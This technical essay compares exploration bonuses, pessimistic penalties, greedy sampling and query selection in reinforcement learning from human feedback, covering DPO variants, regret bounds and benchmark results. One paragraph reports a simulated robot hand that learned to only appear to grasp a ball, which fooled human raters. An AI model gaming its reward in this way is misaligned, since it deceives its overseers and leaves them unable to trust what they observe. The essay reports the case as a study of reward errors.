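An ensemble penalty lowers response B's score because the reward models disagree about it, but an exploration bonus would raise the score for the same reason. Subtracting one standard deviation from each response's mean score favours A, by 0.9 to 0.4, while adding one favours B, by 1.4 to 1.1. The choice between a penalty and a bonus depends mostly on whether further labels will correct the error.

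Suppose A is worth exactly 1.0, and B is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 1.4. Trying B gives 0.9 on average, 0.1 less than A. Once people have established B's value, the policy can keep B if it is worth 1.4 and return to A otherwise, which gives 1.2 on average.

People's answers are noisy, so establishing B's value takes many comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer B to A 60% of the time if B is better and 35% of the time if it is worse. About 40 comparisons distinguish these cases with 95% confidence. Making them loses about 4 points of reward, which a gain of 0.2 per response recovers after about 20 responses. Optimism is clearly right here if people will provide the labels.

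If the reward model is frozen, trying B doesn't improve its estimates. The unpenalised averages already favour A, so the penalty isn't necessary in this example. It becomes necessary when the optimiser can choose among many uncertain responses. Suppose there are 1,000 responses like B, all truly worth 0.9, and their scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be about 2.5, and a policy that maximises the score will prefer that response to A, which is worth 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 2.0, and A only ranks first once the penalty reaches almost four deviations. The penalty therefore has to grow as the optimiser searches more responses.

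A perfectly calibrated reward estimate would remove the need for a penalty. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the average true reward given all the comparisons, which pulls unreliable extreme scores towards the mean. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward. Ordinary fitting doesn't guarantee this equality. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the right behaviour.

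These two cases often arise in the same project at different times. While comparisons are still coming in, a team can use a bonus to choose which behaviour people see. After the last refit, it can use a penalty when training the policy it will release. If a bad attempt could break a robot or hurt someone, caution makes sense even while comparisons are still coming in, because a later correction doesn't undo the damage.

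Some errors in a reward model remain no matter how many labels people provide. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to only appear to grasp a ball, and the people watching approved. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have repeated the mistake, because people needed a better view of the hand to see it. The models in an ensemble fitted to those comparisons would all give the behavior a high score, so a bonus or penalty based on their disagreement would not reveal the error.

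## Whether language models need an exploration bonus

In the robot experiments, a bonus for uncertain behaviour helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A language model starts reinforcement learning in a better position than a robot, because its reference policy already produces good responses some of the time. Random sampling from that policy may give people enough variety to compare without a bonus. There are proofs on both sides, and what they imply depends heavily on the KL coefficient $\beta$.

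### Building optimism into the training objective

It is hard to estimate how uncertain a network with billions of parameters is. Three closely related methods from May 2024 avoid the problem by making the fitting itself optimistic. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The optimal policy under a KL penalty satisfies $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, so every policy implies a reward function. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z$ and leaves an objective that contains only the policy:

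$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \sum \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, asks which is better and refits. Its only exploration is the policy's own randomness.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the common form of the optimistic methods. They all maximise

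$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\, G(\pi),$$

where $G$ is the exploration bonus and $\alpha$ its weight.

The version of Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, called VPO, shows where such a bonus comes from. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, VPO prefers the one under which the best policy would do best. Adding a constant to every reward would raise that value without changing any prediction, so VPO first fixes the zero. It requires the average reward to be zero over the responses of some chosen policy, the calibration policy. The value of the best policy, $\beta \log Z$, then equals

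$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

so the bonus pays the policy for making the calibration policy's responses less likely. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus pays for moving away from what the model usually writes.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 99% of the time and B 1%, $\beta$ is 0.1, and nobody has compared the two. If their rewards are equal, the best achievable value is 0. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, it is 0.53. An optimistic fit limited to these two possibilities selects the second, and the resulting policy gives B more than 99% of the time. If people then compare B with A and find it no better, their answers soon outweigh the bonus.

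XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), ensures that this comparison happens by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Its only other change to online DPO is an added term, $-\alpha \sum \log \pi(\tilde y)$, summed over the reference policy's responses $\tilde y$. The third method, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), also adds an optimism term to the reward fitting. It improved a 7-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter language model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

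For offline feedback, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus, which biases the fit toward reward functions under which even the best policy does badly. This is a form of pessimism that doesn't require an ensemble.

### When random sampling misses the best response

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without a bonus can fail even when there are only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, some reference policy makes every policy that online DPO produces fall short of the optimum by at least 1/8, with a fixed probability, for

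$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}\ \text{rounds}.$$

The reference policy in this example rarely gives the better response, so people rarely get to compare it. At $\beta = 0.05$ the formula gives only 6 rounds, which is harmless, but it gives 259 at 0.02 and about 134,000 at 0.01. According to Li and Yan, OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions found the best coefficient to be around 0.01 to 0.02, so projects have used coefficients small enough to cause this problem.

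In XPO's guarantee, the number of rounds needed grows with coverability instead of a factor of this kind. Coverability measures how well the best single distribution could cover the responses of all candidate policies. With two responses, choosing each with equal probability covers both, so coverability is at most 2 however rarely the reference policy gives one of them. For language, the only general limit on coverability is the number of possible responses, so it is unclear how strong the guarantee is there. The bound on the number of rounds also still grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when the bonus should matter most.

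A bonus can also reduce exploration. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, and Li and Yan construct a case in which this keeps it from learning about the best response. There are three responses. The best has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, while the calibration policy produces the best one more than half the time. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the optimistic fit gives a low reward to the best response, because the calibration policy favours it, and high rewards to the bad ones. The policy then keeps producing the two bad responses, so later comparisons give no information about the best one.

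VPO has at least a 16% probability of staying half a point or more below the optimum for up to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the fit allows. At $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is about 240 million rounds. Sampling from the reference policy would have produced the best response within a few attempts.

Li and Yan's own method compares each policy with the previous one and measures optimism relative to the current policy. Its regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.51, slightly above the usual 0.5. They suspect that removing the exponential factors makes this slightly faster growth unavoidable. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than $10^{112}$ responses of 24 tokens, so the theorem can help in designing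 an algorithm for language but not in predicting how many comparisons it will need. Li and Yan ran no experiments and proved the result only for a setting without prompts.

### How much the bonuses gain

Zhang and colleagues compared three bonuses with plain online DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using a preference model instead of people to compare responses. DEPO is the new bonus, and POPO is the bonus of Chen, Chen and colleagues, whose staged training keeps the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with reward differences. The last column comes from a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, where the program that passed more tests was preferred.

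| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Medium-difficulty coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | – | – | 3.8 |
| Online DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 72.5 | 91.2 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 18.8 |

Online DPO gained 26 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 without an exploration bonus, and the bonuses added 2 to 5 more. They added less than 2 points to the two win rates. The preference model that supplied the training labels also judged these win rates, so they can't be used to detect overoptimisation.

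The gains also depend on tuning $\alpha$. DEPO's win rates fell to 72.4 and 89.6 at twice the default weight, and to 72.2 and 90.2 at a tenth of the default. All four figures are slightly below those of online DPO, which has no such weight to tune.

DEPO is meant to direct exploration towards comparisons unlike any so far. It represents each response by the average of the language model's last-layer activations and takes the difference $\psi$ between the two responses' vectors. The uncertainty of the pair is

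$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi},$$

where $V$ is built up from the differences in all earlier comparisons. If those comparisons already varied a lot in the direction of $\psi$, then $b$ is small. The collected comparisons did cover the space of these vectors somewhat more evenly than with the other methods.

The gains are hard to credit to $b$, though. The implementation sets $\gamma$ so that a typical $b$ is about 0.02, then adds $b$ to a reward term inside a sigmoid. Since $b$ doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, it can only change how strongly the bonus pushes on each stored response. Adding 0.02 changes the slope of a sigmoid by at most 2%, so only pairs with many times the typical uncertainty would get a noticeably different push.

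Their experiments also raise doubts about XPO's way of choosing comparisons. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5% after three rounds. Drawing one from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy gave 91.7% and a much lower average reward. This fits Li and Yan's argument that comparisons against a weak policy become uninformative.

On small artificial problems, Cen and colleagues compared VPO with the same fitting method without optimism, averaging results over 50 runs. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO did slightly worse for the first 100 rounds but better in the long run.

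### Why greedy sampling can be enough

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues prove that none of this is necessary, at least as $T$ grows. Greedy sampling means fitting the reward, computing the optimal policy for it under the KL penalty, and sampling from that policy. In their algorithm the second response in each comparison always comes from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1/\beta$, the regret is at most of the order

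$$e^{\eta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $d$ measures their complexity, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Ordinary bandit problems have a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is 14.

Two properties of the KL penalty make this possible. The first is that small errors in the fitted reward cause very small losses. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. If the fitted reward wrongly favours one of them by 0.2, the policy falls 0.005 short of the best value of the penalized objective. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces the shortfall to 0.00125. The loss depends on the squared error, which shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\log T$. Without the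 penalty, a small error can make the policy switch completely to the wrong response. The loss then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the total grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

The other property replaces the exploration bonus. Every candidate policy has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\eta r}/Z$ with $r$ between 0 and 1. Both $e^{\eta r}$ and $Z$ lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, so

$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

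No fitted reward, however wrong, can stop the policy from giving a response that the reference policy gives, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem, one unlucky estimate can make a greedy algorithm permanently stop choosing the best option. A response is also at most $e^\eta$ times more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference policy, so the comparisons eventually cover the responses that the optimal policy is likely to give.

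The argument is convincing at $\beta = 1$, where $e^\eta$ is 2.7, but at $\beta = 0.05$ $e^\eta$ is about $5 \times 10^8$. A greedy policy could then give a response two billionths as often as the reference policy does, which in practice means never. The regret bound contains the same factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy of this form can't have a regret of more than 2 in one round, and the bound doesn't improve on that limit until there have been hundreds of millions of rounds, even if all its other factors are ignored. For offline feedback, Wu and colleagues prove that greedy fitting needs no pessimism either, but at $\beta = 0.05$ their theorem requires about $10^{20}/\epsilon$ comparisons to guarantee a result within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

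Their simulations used $\eta = 1$ and six possible actions, and greedy sampling and optimism had almost the same regret, with optimism slightly ahead. The paper leaves open whether the factor $e^\eta$ is necessary, but Xie and colleagues' example suggests that some exponential factor is. The same failure occurs when all the comparisons come from the reference policy, so drawing half of them from it shouldn't help much. The two results are compatible because greedy sampling works eventually, but can take extremely long when $\beta$ is small.

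### Which responses are worth finding

These worst cases may be rarer than they look, because the theorems measure regret against the best policy under the KL penalty. That policy has little use for a response that the reference policy almost never gives, unless the response is much better. Suppose one response is better than all the others by 0.5, the others are equally good, and $\beta = 0.05$:

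| Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the optimal policy | Loss from never finding it | Average number of samples until it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | 0.27 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 0.001 | 1 million |

In this example, finding a response adds almost nothing to the objective if the response is hard to find, but a lot if it is easy to find. This no longer holds if the response's advantage is 1 instead of 0.5. The optimal policy would then give the response 83% of the time even if the reference policy gives it once in 100 million attempts, and missing it would lower the objective by 0.09.

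The regret also excludes any value people would see in a rare response beyond what the penalty allows. If a correct proof appears once in a billion attempts, a greedy algorithm can have almost no regret without ever finding it.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, redefines regret to count only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, ignoring the policy's probabilities. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. The proof assumes that under every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed amount, so a slightly wrong reward still ranks the right response first. The probability of a fit bad enough to change the top response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses add up to a finite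 total.

The margin condition requires a unique best response. This is a strong assumption for language, where one can usually change a comma in the best response without making it worse. Kang argues that people can't distinguish such near-ties anyway, but the condition as stated still rules them out. In his simulation, as he acknowledges, the true reward meets the condition but not every candidate reward does. Choosing the highest-ranked response still reached almost zero regret well before round 100, at $\eta$ of 1, 2 and 3.

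With two responses per comparison, the upper bound on total regret contains a factor of $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ is the size of the largest reward after centring. At a realistic $\eta$ of 20, with $B = 0.5$, this factor exceeds $10^{34}$. Kang's offline theorem avoids the factor because all the comparisons come from the reference policy, but it still requires more comparisons if informative responses are rare under that policy.

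### Exploring through the choice of queries

The largest reported gain from exploration comes from a system that gives the policy no bonus for uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 varied prompts. For each batch of 64 prompts, the system requested one comparison per prompt, then updated its reward model and the policy. A separate, larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, supplied the comparisons.

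For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, which make 120 pairs. A set of 100 small networks on top of the shared reward model predicts the preference for every pair, and the system selects the pair on which these predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

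With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched offline training on 200,000. The tenfold gain combines several changes, and the four versions that Asghari and colleagues compared help to separate them:

| Version | Source of the compared responses | Reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Trained once, after all comparisons |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest retraining | Retrained from the start every 25,600 comparisons |
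| Online | Current policy, random pair of sixteen | Updated every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Current policy, most disputed pair of sixteen | Updated every 64 comparisons |

All three alternatives did much better than the offline version. Moving from offline to online feedback brought a large gain without any estimate of uncertainty, and choosing the disputed pairs brought another. Some of the first gain may come from clearer training signals rather than fresher comparisons, because the offline version trains the policy on random pairs of responses, while the online version also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen.

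The result on disputed pairs seems to contradict Gleave and Irving, who found that choosing comparisons by disagreement between language reward models worked no better than choosing at random. But the models in Gleave and Irving's ensemble started out nearly identical. Asghari and colleagues add a fixed random network to each of the 100 predictors, which keeps their predictions different until data bring them into agreement. They also choose among pairs of responses that the current policy wrote for the same prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving chose from an existing dataset.

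### Why online training collapsed

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while in these experiments and then got rapidly worse. Stopping before the drop or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave up some of the performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to every training signal. If $p$ is the predicted probability that people prefer response $Y$ to $Y'$, the policy's parameters move in the direction

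$$\left(p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(Y),$$

together with a penalty for straying from a moving average of recent policies.

The system uses each pair in both orders. At $p = 0.7$ and without $\epsilon$, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. These cancel, so the update controls only the difference between the two responses. Both can become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster, and the lost probability goes to text that nobody has compared. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals are +0.25 and −0.15, so the update on balance favours text that the policy wrote. This explanation is plausible but untested, though Cen and colleagues describe a similar known failure of DPO, in which training makes even the preferred responses less likely.

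Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model. Their best attempt beat the offline version but did much worse than the online version with a reward model. XPO, VPO and DEPO all work without a reward model, so their exploration bonuses may be improving the weaker of the two approaches.

### How far the tenfold gain can be trusted

A much-quoted figure from the same work, a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

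$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed versions, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each. They then read off how many offline comparisons would match a million of the other kind. The answer, a billion, is 5,000 times as many as any offline run used.

The projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Going from 20,000 to a million comparisons multiplies the online data by 50, and for the projection to hold, this must have the same effect as multiplying the offline data by 5,000, or roughly $50^{2.2}$. If the power were 1.5 instead of 2.2, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, which overoptimisation could prevent.

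The tenfold gain was measured, but the same reward model was used to label the queries and calculate the final win rates. Its labels consistently follow the Bradley–Terry formula, while people disagree with each other and get tired. People might also find disputed pairs hard to judge, so the most informative queries for a simulated teacher could produce the least reliable human answers. Using people would also slow training, since 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 mean more than 300 pauses for labels. Asghari and colleagues deliberately leave out some details needed to reproduce the system.

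### Whether the two sides disagree

The system trains its policy on the reward model's best estimate, as greedy sampling does, and uses uncertainty only to choose what feedback to request, so its success isn't evidence for adding an exploration bonus to the policy's objective. It isn't evidence for the theorems about greedy sampling either, because they assume a penalty that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference. This system's penalty keeps the policy close only to a recent version of itself, so the policy can drift far from its starting point over the course of training.

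Choosing queries well seems to be a safer way to explore than adding a bonus. It can't distort what the policy is trained to do, and a poor uncertainty estimate only wastes some comparisons. In Nabail and colleagues' robot simulations, better queries also helped more than a bonus for uncertain rewards. A team training a general assistant, where the reference policy often writes good responses, could reasonably start with online feedback and well-chosen pairs, without a bonus.

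Choosing among sixteen responses helps only if a good one is among them. A response that the policy gives 1% of the time appears in about 15% of such sets, and one that it gives once in a million attempts appears in about one set in 60,000. Optimistic objectives are designed for the second case, but researchers have mostly tested them on chat benchmarks that resemble the first. Supervised training on a few examples of the rare behaviour may be a more efficient remedy. Raising its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the average number of samples needed to find it by a factor of a thousand, which can bring it within reach of ordinary sampling.
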